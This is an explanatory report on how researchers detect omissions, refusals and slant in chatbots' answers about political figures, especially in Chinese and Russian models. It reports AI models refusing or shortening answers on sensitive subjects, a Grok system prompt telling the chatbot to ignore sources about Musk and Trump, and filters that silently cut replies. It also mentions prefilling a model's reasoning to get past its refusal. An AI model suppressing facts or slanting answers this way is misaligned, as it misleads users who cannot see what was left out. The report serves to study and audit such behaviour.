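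The norms cover what a person did but largely miss what others did to them. Liu's imprisonment violated his rights, but he neither advanced nor harmed freedom from arbitrary arrest by going to prison. A description that mentioned his campaign for free speech but left out his sentence could still pass the test for every norm. His Nobel Prize isn't on the list either. For dissidents and jailed journalists, the study's list can therefore lack the facts that an informed reader would consider most salient.

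### How one refusal changes the count

In the paper, the 80% threshold applies only to models that give a valid description of the person, so a model that refuses or describes the wrong person is left out of the calculation. If *n* models give valid descriptions and *m* of them mention a fact, the fact is expected when *m/n* is at least 0.8.

Suppose the eleven models from outside China all mention an accusation against a Chinese official and none of the three Chinese models does. If all three Chinese models describe the official, agreement is 11/14, or 78.6%, so the accusation is not an expected fact and the study records no omission. If one of them refuses instead, agreement rises to 11/13, or 84.6%. The accusation is now an expected fact, and the study records that the other two omitted it, even though their replies are the same as before.

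| Chinese models that refuse | Models that mention the fact | Agreement | Omissions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 14 | 78.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 11 of 13 | 84.6% | 2 |
| 2 | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 0 |

This problem applies beyond the one example. With 14 models or fewer, agreement falls below 80% if three or more omit a fact. The study therefore cannot record an omission that all three Chinese models share, even if the other eleven all report the fact. It can only detect omissions by one or two models.

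Noels and colleagues warn that the method may err in the other direction, overstating omissions by non-Western models because most of the panel is Western. That is a fair concern about which facts the panel emphasises. But when all 14 models describe a person, the nine American, French and Israeli models can't reach 80% alone. At least three of the five Chinese and Russian models must also mention the fact.

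How refusals are counted also affects the results of newer tests. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured whether models analyse legally equivalent conflicts differently when the countries change. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest differences, but these shrank substantially when the researchers excluded pairs in which a model had refused to answer or rejected the premise.

### What the omission rates can support

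In English, the panel agreed on at least one crime accusation against 641 people, including nine of the 57 people born in China (16%) and 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia (25%). The panel may have had fewer accusations to agree on for people born in China, or the Chinese models may have left out the same accusations and so kept agreement below 80%. The published figures fit both explanations.

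Wenxiaoyan omitted an expected accusation for three of the nine. The panel agreed on praise for fighting crimes for ten people born in China, and Wenxiaoyan omitted that praise for four of them. These were the highest rates in the panel. Noels and colleagues describe Wenxiaoyan as seldom refusing to answer about Chinese figures but omitting a good deal about them.

Wenxiaoyan omitted a good deal about everyone, so the results are good evidence that it left out more than other models but weak evidence that it gave people born in China special treatment. Its omission rate for accusations was 28.1% for people born in Africa and 18.1% across all regions, while the other 13 entries ranged from 6.1% to 10.1%. If it had treated the nine people born in China exactly like the rest, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that it omitted an accusation for three or more of them.

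Wenxiaoyan's replies were also short, averaging 1,052 tokens against 2,884 for DeepSeek and 2,805 for Qwen. A shorter reply has less room for accusations, and Noels and colleagues did not control for length. But Claude's replies were slightly shorter, at 1,011 tokens, and it omitted accusations for only 10.0% of people, so brevity probably doesn't explain all of Wenxiaoyan's rate. This comparison is rough because the two models' averages pool different languages.

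GPT-4o's results show why it is risky to infer a motive from omissions. It omitted an expected accusation for 23.4% of people born in Russia, though OpenAI has no evident reason to protect them. That was the highest rate in the panel for that group, compared with 2.1% for YandexGPT. YandexGPT's rate may be low partly because of its refusals, since the percentages appear to be shares of everyone in a group, including people the model declined to describe, for whom no omission could be recorded.

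Birthplace is also a crude guide to politics. People born in the same region can include both a head of government and the opponents that government jailed. A model protects the leader if it omits an accusation and harms the opponents if it omits praise, but the regional rates do not show which kind of person it described incompletely.

### Omission tests in 2026

All the models in the study date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of its omission measure on 2026 models. Omission remains a minor subject in model testing. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), which tests how models represent religions in everyday ethical advice, reports that no earlier benchmark had focused mainly on omission.

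Some studies use similar terms but measure other things. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, analysed more than 700,000 replies from 15 models and found "soft moderation" in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones. The term covers evasive replies, which are closer to deflections than to omissions. *PolitNuggets* (2026) is closer to measuring omission, because it scores machine-written biographies against facts that researchers have verified in source pages. However, it covers only public officials, so it cannot test what a model leaves out about a minister's jailed critic. It also warns that such systems may under-represent political figures from outside the United States and the English-speaking world.

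Another approach needs no panel because it compares a model's answer with the model's own reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* asked DeepSeek's R1 to comment on its 646 topics in Chinese, then checked whether each topic's keywords appeared in the visible reasoning and in the answer. For 72 topics, the reasoning contained at least one keyword and the answer contained none. This didn't happen with any of 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui. An answer with none of the keywords has usually changed the subject, so most of the 72 are probably deflections. The method also can't detect a fact that is missing from both the reasoning and the answer.

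Current chatbots also leave out important facts for reasons unrelated to politics. In a test for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 how many excess deaths a supplementary analysis had attributed to heat waves in northern China in June 2023. The answer was 1,308, compared with 1,036 in the main analysis. All three models referred to the main findings but left out the number, although Gemini 3 identified the table that contains it. When the researchers supplied the web address, GPT-6 gave the correct figure, which suggests a failure of search or reading. If the models had been Chinese, a tester might have mistaken the same omission for censorship.

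*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a way to detect such gaps in chatbots' summaries of web pages without relying on a judge to notice them. The tester alters one fact in the source text and measures how much less the altered source supports the existing summary. If support barely changes, the summary probably left the fact out. This measure distinguished omissions consistently in four models with published weights, although the wording of the source also affected it. The method needs a source text, so it doesn't apply when a model answers from its weights alone. The tester also still has to choose which fact to alter.

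## Where the restriction sits

A biography that omits a prison sentence reads the same whether the model never learned about the sentence, learned to avoid it or followed an operator's instruction to leave it out. The cause matters because it determines how many people the restriction affects. Propaganda in a widely used collection of web text can influence models from many companies, while an instruction in one company's app affects only that app's users. Each cause also tends to leave distinct evidence, although little of it is conclusive alone.

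### State media in the training data

A government that controls newspapers and websites controls part of the text that AI companies collect from the internet. If official praise for a leader recurs on thousands of pages, a model trained on them is likely to repeat it when asked about that leader, even if nobody at the AI company intended this. A typical sign is a slant that varies with the language of the question, because the model learned from different text in each language.

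Waight, Yang and colleagues followed this process through six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that closely resembled state-scripted news articles or material from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, that is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate is far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, peaking at 24% for keywords about the party's plenary meetings.

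Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that official phrasing also circulates through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer that excluded state news agencies' websites would therefore still collect much of that phrasing.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised official phrases. *Memorization Evidence* describes the test, in which each model was given the first half of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general web text. The models completed 3 to 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the web phrases. Newer and larger models completed more. A correct completion is good evidence that a model has learned from the phrase, but it doesn't show how much the phrase influences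 other answers.

To measure influence, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a model with published weights. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that they chose it because its original training data included almost no Chinese state media. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, it called China democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

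According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, Llama's answers also became more favourable after training on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and even on general text from CulturaX. Scripted news had the strongest effect, but part of the shift apparently comes from Chinese web text in general, which itself contains official material. The experiment also put the state media at the end of training, so no later post-training could have weakened its effect. The 80% figure therefore shows that the process works, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly it affects ChatGPT.

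The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Osmonbekov reports rates ranging from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models also described governments more favourably in the local language than in English. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the researchers call this last result correlational and believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

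The commercial models in the paper were versions such as GPT-4o, but the researchers have since repeated the language test on newer ones. *Model Audit* reports that all nine models in the new test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. In a separate comparison between models, V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages, so a small gap doesn't mean that a model is neutral. A gap suggests an influence from training data, but even a large one could have other causes, because post-training can also differ between languages.

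Those tests mostly concerned leaders and institutions. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, included 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained for exercising their human rights. They sent "tell me about" requests to seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, covering each of these people, censored keywords, other sensitive subjects and 491 random nouns. They wrote each request in both Simplified Chinese characters, used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar stayed the same, so translation differences could hardly affect the result. They put each request to each model ten times.

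In one pair of replies, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs, an ethnic minority in north-western China, differently depending on whether it was asked in Simplified or Traditional Chinese characters. The Simplified reply covered their festivals, music and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while the Traditional reply described surveillance, mass detention and forced indoctrination. The Simplified reply is an especially clear omission because the same chatbot supplied the missing facts in the other script.

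To look for this pattern on a larger scale, Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to distinguish articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from those in Chinese Wikipedia. When tested on news articles outside its training data, the program classified 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* as uncensored. When the questions were in Chinese, the program rated significantly more of the replies in Simplified Chinese as censored for four of the seven models. Training data is a plausible reason. The researchers found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government, state media and similar sites in Common Crawl, a web archive that many companies use as a source of training text.

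The refusal counts are much weaker evidence. The models refused 9,835 requests in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified, the opposite of what one would expect if censored mainland text had taught them to refuse. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals in Traditional. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but that test is too lenient. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so many of the refusals probably reflect ordinary safety training.

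### Refusals learned in post-training

A restriction learned in post-training is part of the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. The model usually gives similar replies to questions about a recognisable group of subjects. If it normally writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may also be very short or missing.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined refusals by DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of R1 that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. When the model refused, it usually left its reasoning empty and apologised. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and answers, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning, but 40% of the replies with empty reasoning were not refusals.

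If half of the 300 replies were refusals, the two figures imply the following counts:

| | Reasoning stopped at once | Reasoning continued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Did not refuse | 96 | 54 | 150 |

Recall uses only the first row. It measures how often refusals came with an early stop, not how often an early stop led to a refusal. The second row shows that the stop was also common in replies that weren't refusals. Rager and colleagues found it before short harmless answers and before longer answers that followed the Communist Party's position.

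Even if every early stop had come with a refusal, the stops might not have caused the refusals. If DeepSeek's training examples on Tiananmen consisted of empty reasoning followed by an apology, the model would learn to produce both whenever it recognised the subject, even if neither affected the other. To find out whether stopping early causes refusals, researchers have to force the stop without changing the question.

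Rager and colleagues forced the model to stop reasoning early on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused only three, including one about types of tea and their origins. Stopping early may have more effect on sensitive subjects, which this experiment did not include. When researchers instead write the start of the model's reasoning, it can go on to describe the Tiananmen protests, which it otherwise refuses to discuss.

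They also measured the scores that the model assigned to "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its reply. The gap between the two scores was on average 3.43 times as large after a forced stop as after normal reasoning, which they interpret as a stronger tendency to refuse. That is correct only if "Sorry" already had the higher score, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

A comparison with the original Llama-3.3-70B is better evidence that the restriction came from DeepSeek's later training. Llama answered questions on subjects such as Taiwan, protests and human rights in China, but DeepSeek's version, which shares the same pretraining, refused them. DeepSeek may not have chosen every refused subject, though. Rager and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish deliberate training from a model's accidental extension of what it learned.

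Their result is also hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, in which Naseh and colleagues found almost no restriction in the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. DeepSeek-R1-70B appears to be one of the six. The two teams used different questions and may have run the model with different settings. Some software makes a model start reasoning before every reply, which could remove a restriction that depends on the model skipping its reasoning.

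A restriction removed by retraining can return when the model is compressed. Perplexity retrained R1 and Llama-based versions of it to answer political questions, and found no remaining censorship in its own tests. Rager and colleagues confirmed this for the full-precision 70B model, but found that a compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of subjects sensitive in China. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been serving the compressed copy, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Many people who download models also use compressed copies, so two people running different copies of the same model at home can get different answers about Tiananmen.

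### Instructions from the operator

An operator can add a restriction to the system prompt without retraining the model. The restriction applies to everyone who uses the service as soon as the operator saves the change, and ends as soon as the operator deletes it. If a chatbot's answers change suddenly and no new model has been released, there is reason to suspect the system prompt, although a new filter could have the same effect.

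In February 2025, users asked Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most disinformation. Its visible reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A model's description of its own rules is usually poor evidence, but xAI confirmed this instruction. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

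Babuschkin's account comes from the company with the most to lose, and it doesn't explain why one employee could change a public chatbot's instructions without review. Whether the company or a single employee wanted the change would also make little difference to users. An instruction to ignore sources leads to omissions, because the chatbot still answers and the reader can't tell which articles it ignored. Users discovered this instruction only because Grok displayed its reasoning.

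Nobody seems to have measured how much the instruction changed Grok's answers while it was in force. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) cites press reports that Grok avoided or reframed claims about people connected with xAI, but its own tests did not include Grok.

### Filters that block or delete text

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* explains that China's rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which gives them a strong reason to use service filters. Yu described a simple kind of filter in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* in early 2024. It looks for terms such as the names of party leaders, and if one appears in the question or the answer, the user has to restart the conversation. Such a filter ignores context, so it can also block text that nobody would consider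 political.

Potash (2026) came across such blocking by accident while testing six models on a guessing game for *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*. In the game, one copy of a model sees up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asks yes-or-no questions to identify the one given to a second copy. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, rejected every request that contained all 1,024 paragraphs, citing "potentially unsafe or sensitive content". Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, rejected most of its largest requests as "high risk". Neither company indicated which part of the text caused the rejections.

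Potash found the cause by repeatedly splitting the collection in half and resubmitting the parts, which took 105 requests for Moonshot's first search. Three paragraphs triggered Moonshot's filter. They were about a class of Taiwanese frigates; Luo Longji, an intellectual and early human rights advocate whom the Communist Party purged; and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The paragraph on Cheng also triggered Z.ai's filter. Potash stopped the Z.ai search once the remaining text passed, so the other two paragraphs might have triggered that filter as well.

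A filter for sexual content might have reacted to the paragraph on Cheng, which says the authorities accused him of "soliciting prostitutes", which he denies. Z.ai accepted the paragraph when Potash deleted that sentence, but the sentence also described Cheng's detention. Because Potash didn't remove the two parts separately, the test doesn't show which one triggered the filter. The paragraphs on Luo and the frigates contain no sexual references, which makes a political explanation more likely for Moonshot.

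The filter's location is clearer than the reason for it. The companies rejected the requests as a whole and did not charge for them, which suggests that the check took place before the model did any work. The game did not ask for an opinion or biography of Cheng, so a request to summarise a long report could have received the same error because of a single paragraph about him. Moonshot's filter let two requests through before blocking ten identical ones in a row, so a tester who tried only once might have concluded that there was no filter.

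A filter on answers leaves a different trace, because the user may see part of the answer before it disappears. AIthropology Lab recorded this in November 2026, when DeepSeek's text about the deletion of feminist posts vanished from the screen. The text had included a call for "factual and balanced information" and a statement that China's internet regulator targets the promotion of "extreme feminism". The regulator had indeed announced such a campaign in January 2025. The Lab saw text disappear twice that night while testing nine models with six questions in Spanish and Chinese.

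Jimmy Lai's case is more directly about a politically sensitive person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks testing AI agents, models that can search the web and use other software on a person's behalf. One agent, Quinn, ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A researcher gave it the headline that a Hong Kong court had jailed Lai for 20 years and asked what had happened, why and what it meant. The second-hand account of Kimi's stalled reply about Lai's trial appears to describe this test.

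In the researchers' transcript, Quinn's visible reasoning listed Lai's age, his British citizenship, the charges of sedition and collusion with foreign forces, the closure of his newspaper *Apple Daily*, and criticism of his sentence from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United Nations. It then began a list of what his sentence meant, but broke off after the words "Escalation of" with the message "An unknown error occurred". Quinn could evidently produce the main facts, but the researcher never received an answer.

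As with Lai, Quinn failed when a researcher asked about Can Rager, lead author of *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, and his work on DeepSeek. The first reply broke off as Quinn began to describe the findings. In a later attempt, Quinn switched to Chinese mid-sentence, said that it could not answer the question for the time being and suggested changing the subject, before the reply ended in the same error.

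The failures about Rager may have a technical cause. Both replies broke off where Quinn's text contained one of the special markers that separate a model's reasoning from its answer, and software that mistook the marker for a real instruction could have crashed. That wouldn't explain the Chinese refusal or the failure about Lai, where the transcript shows no such marker. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to Moonshot's API and report that they occurred repeatedly on sensitive subjects. Their explanation is the most likely one, but they do not report how often Quinn failed on comparable news from elsewhere, such as the jailing of a publisher in another country.

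A block on a name can also look political when it isn't. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It stopped with an error whenever it was about to produce the name. Some suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had arranged for his name to be blocked. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company restored it within days.

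ChatGPT also stopped at several other names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had reported the crime. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation. A crude block on their names would have prevented further false claims, so legal caution explains these two cases much better than politics does. The errors occurred in ChatGPT but not in OpenAI's API, which suggests that the app had a filter. If ChatGPT had been unable to write Jimmy Lai's name, many observers would probably have taken it for censorship.

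### Comparing versions of the same model

Testers outside a company can't inspect its filters or, in most cases, its system prompt. But they can put the same questions to the company's own app, a copy of the model hosted by another company, and a copy they run themselves. They can then narrow down where the restriction sits by seeing which versions show it.

| Location of the restriction | Developer's app | Copy hosted by another company | Downloaded copy | Typical trace |
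|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Present | Present | Present | Slant that varies with the language of the question |
| Post-training | Present | Present, unless the host changes the model or its settings | Present, with the same exception | Similar refusals or stock statements on a group of subjects |
| Operator's instructions | Present | Absent, unless the host adds similar ones | Absent | Sudden change without a new model |
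| Service filter | Present | Absent, unless the host has its own | Absent | Rejected request, error or vanishing text |

If a downloaded copy answers normally, the restriction probably comes from the system prompt or a filter. If the copy refuses, the cause is in the weights, but it could come from the training data or from post-training. To tell which, researchers need a second model with the same pretraining, such as the original Llama in Rager and colleagues' comparison.

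The comparison works only if the versions contain the same model. Companies update their apps without notice, and a host may compress the weights or change how the model starts its replies. Testers also have to repeat each question, because answers can vary between attempts. In an early comparison, Yu put seven political statements and some open questions to Chinese models on their official services and on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. DeepSeek's answers followed the government's position in both places, which suggests that the cause was in the weights. Answers from Baichuan and Alibaba's Qwen often differed between the two places, but they also sometimes changed when she repeated a question in the same place.

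Arbabi and Kerschbaum made a more systematic comparison in June 2026. They put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to eight models, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon. One measure represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers and calculates its distance from the other models' replies. The other uses a separate AI model to score replies for signs such as evasiveness and refusal. On both measures, R1 on DeepSeek's service differed significantly from the rest, but Amazon's copy did not. When the questions were about subjects sensitive in the United States, neither version stood out.

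The same pattern appeared at Meta. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked 50 questions about sensitive subjects related to the company, its chatbot differed clearly from the other models, while the published Llama 4 model behind it did not. In both cases the simplest explanation is that the company added the restriction to its service. However, the measures only compare a model with the others in the test, most of which are Western, so a model with the same gaps could pass. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different set of models might give different results.

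The finding about Amazon's copy conflicts with several reports that R1's restrictions remain in its weights. Naseh and colleagues obtained thousands of stock statements from R1 without DeepSeek's app filters. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes three large open-weight models as heavily censored, including a May 2025 version of R1. All three had honesty scores below 30% before the researchers tried to raise them. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain either result.

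The difference may come from the questions or from Amazon's software, but neither explanation has been tested. GPT-4o wrote the questions in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit, and some may have been too mild to trigger a restriction in the weights. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because R1 also restricted nearly nine in ten of the questions that GPT-4o wrote for Naseh and colleagues. Amazon's software may make R1 reason before it answers. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 skipped its reasoning on restricted questions, so a host that prevented this could change the replies without changing the weights.

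Amazon's hosted version of R1 answered these 100 questions much like other companies' models. This doesn't show that the published weights are free of restrictions, or that every other host will get the same result. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by running the published weights on their own computers with Arbabi and Kerschbaum's questions, once letting the model skip its reasoning and once requiring it to reason.

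Restrictions can also move from one layer to another. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on replies collected from DeepSeek's own service. The Llama model's answers on subjects sensitive in China began to diverge from those of other models after a single pass through the data, and diverged more when a larger share of the data came from DeepSeek. If a filter or system prompt had shaped some of those replies, its effect was now part of the Llama model's weights, so comparing the app with a downloaded copy would no longer reveal its origin.

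## Telling state censorship from general caution

Finding a restriction in a model's weights or in a filter doesn't explain why it is there. Pan and Xu expected a correct answer about the Chinese journalist Gao Yu to mention her arrest. If a chatbot refuses to discuss her, its developer may have restricted the subject to satisfy the Chinese government. The developer may instead avoid controversy everywhere, in which case the chatbot would be just as likely to refuse to discuss a jailed journalist in Turkey. Or the model may have learned so little about Gao that it is honest to decline.

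State pressure and caution can also coincide. A company that fears a fine may block a name without being told to. This is cautious, but it is also censorship, because the company is restricting political information to satisfy an authority. It is more useful to distinguish caution about one government from caution about politics in general, which researchers can do by asking the same question about different countries.

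In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) treated censorship as a kind of refusal tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content. They did not study omission or selective framing ("soft" censorship). They built 3,600 prompts, half from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld and half from questions sensitive in China, which they rewrote for other countries. They used GPT-4o to reduce each prompt to its topics, then asked seven models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. They reasoned that a model that refuses even this is reacting to the politics of the subject, not to a harmful request.

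The idea is sensible, but the results depend heavily on how censorship is defined. The highest rate of "censorship", 26.7%, belonged to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 4.8% and GPT-4o 7%. Llama's figure is also misleading because it excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up about 3.5% of all its replies. Yadav and colleagues count any rate above zero as some form of censorship, but the test doesn't identify any authority that Meta or OpenAI was trying to satisfy, so the reasons for these refusals on political subjects are unknown.

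### What China requires of chatbot companies

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023).

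Pan and Xu describe the articles that bear on political subjects. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC before launch. Article 21 allows the authorities to punish violations under existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

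Article 4 prohibits kinds of content without listing names, so a company has to decide whether a short biography of Gao Yu would harm the nation's image. Technical standards are more specific. According to CEIAS, a provider must submit a test set of 2,000 questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. Refusals and answers within state-approved limits both count as acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they do not publish.

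These standards give developers a reason both to restrict political answers and to avoid refusing everything. Reciting a stock official statement is a convenient way to do both, which may help explain why R1 did so often in the study by Naseh and colleagues.

The CAC enforces the rules. According to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu, specialised CAC teams audited Chinese models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. CEIAS reports that 238 services completed registration in 2024 and that the total had reached 611 by November 2025. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to its public account, BaiChuan, a Chinese model company, stopped using questionable data sources, and two other firms improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

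That account is better evidence of motive than any chatbot's reply, because the regulator itself describes companies changing their products under its supervision. State pressure on Chinese developers is therefore certain, but the account doesn't show how much of a particular refusal that pressure explains. This is especially unclear when the person asking is outside China or uses a downloaded copy, because the rules for mainland services do not obviously cover either case.

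### What Russia asks of Yandex and Sber

Russia's rules for AI models are newer and much vaguer. President Vladimir Putin signed a framework law in July 2026 (Гончарук, 2026, *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*). The law creates two categories of approved model, "sovereign" and "national", which must both comply with Russian law and traditional spiritual and moral values.

*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) names YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat as examples of models within the law's scope. Approved models get state support, and from March 2027 the government can reserve certain uses for them, so Yandex and Sber have a commercial reason to seek approval. The law leaves the procedure for checking a model's values to later regulations. The bill had become milder before it reached parliament. *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru,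 2026) reports that the revised version dropped compulsory labelling of AI content and postponed the rules on liability.

Older prohibitions probably have more influence on how Russian chatbots answer today. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, an article about an earlier draft of the law, explains that the authorities keep adding people to the list of "foreign agents" and universities to the list of "undesirable" organisations. Developers can update a filter far faster than they can retrain a model, so most Russian chatbots use a filter to protect their makers from administrative or criminal liability.

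T-invariant gives the example of *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel caught up in the official campaign against "LGBT influence". Asked about the book directly, Yandex's assistant Alice will most likely reply that it doesn't know enough to answer. But it can give substantive information about the book when asked indirectly, so the reply is more likely a legal precaution than a sign of missing data.

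Russian officials do not always want silence, though. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" after it dodged questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. A developer that only wanted to please the government could have made the chatbot repeat the official view. Yandex seems to have preferred no answer to a risky one. Noels and colleagues measured the high refusal rates for Russian models in 2024, two years before the new law, so that law can't have caused them.

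A model's country of origin can be hard to establish. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* quotes Yandex as saying that it began training its Alice model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B-base. If Alice gives an odd answer about a Chinese dissident, the cause could be Alibaba's training data rather than Russian government influence. Alice is less likely to have inherited a refusal, because a base model has not gone through the post-training that usually produces refusals.

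### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu made the most direct attempt to test state pressure against other explanations. In June 2023 they wrote 145 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. They based the questions on events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Almost all the questions begin "Please tell me about", and many name a person, such as Liu Xiaobo, Jimmy Lai, the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang or the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan.

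Pan and Xu held 100 separate conversations with each of nine models, asking every question once per conversation and shuffling the order each time, but they could not complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot. The table gives refusal rates in Chinese for eight of the nine models. It also gives the average length of non-refusal answers, for all 145 questions and for 30 that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive. A range of lengths means they ran the model at more than one randomness setting.

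| Model (country, year tested) | Refused | Answer length, all questions (characters) | Answer length, less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36% | 386–425 | 579–602 |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% | 244–251 | 321–325 |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (US, 2023) | 2.8% | 328 | 331 |
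| GPT-3.5 (US, 2023) | 0% | 513–518 | 541–550 |
| GPT-4 (US, 2023) | between 0 and 2.8% | 382–390 | 413–416 |
| GPT-4o (US, 2025) | 0% | 965–998 | 1,102–1,125 |

The difference in refusals is very large, but the difference in length is less clear than Pan and Xu's summary suggests. They report that Chinese models still gave shorter answers on average after they removed the refusals, but GPT-4o's very long answers account for much of this, and ChatGLM wrote more than GPT-4. Comparing each model with itself is more informative. DeepSeek's answers were about 31% shorter across all the questions than on the less sensitive ones, and those of BaiChuan and Ernie Bot were 20 to 23% shorter, while the drop for the American models in the table was at most 12%. So three of the four Chinese models seem to have given shorter answers on sensitive subjects even when they didn't refuse.

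Accuracy differs less clearly by country. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, but the rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10%. BaiChuan's low rate is weaker evidence of accuracy because it refuses most questions and so has fewer chances to get one wrong.

Pan and Xu define censorship strictly, as restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. But they measure only refusal, brevity and error, all of which can have other causes. Their list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know" and "I do not have", so a short, honest admission of ignorance could count as a refusal. They therefore considered several other explanations for the gap.

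#### Language and training data

Chinese models may have learned from Chinese text with gaps left by decades of censorship. If so, they should do worse in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu asked the questions in both languages (Ernie Bot received only the Chinese ones) and found that models refused more often in Chinese. But switching languages made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one.

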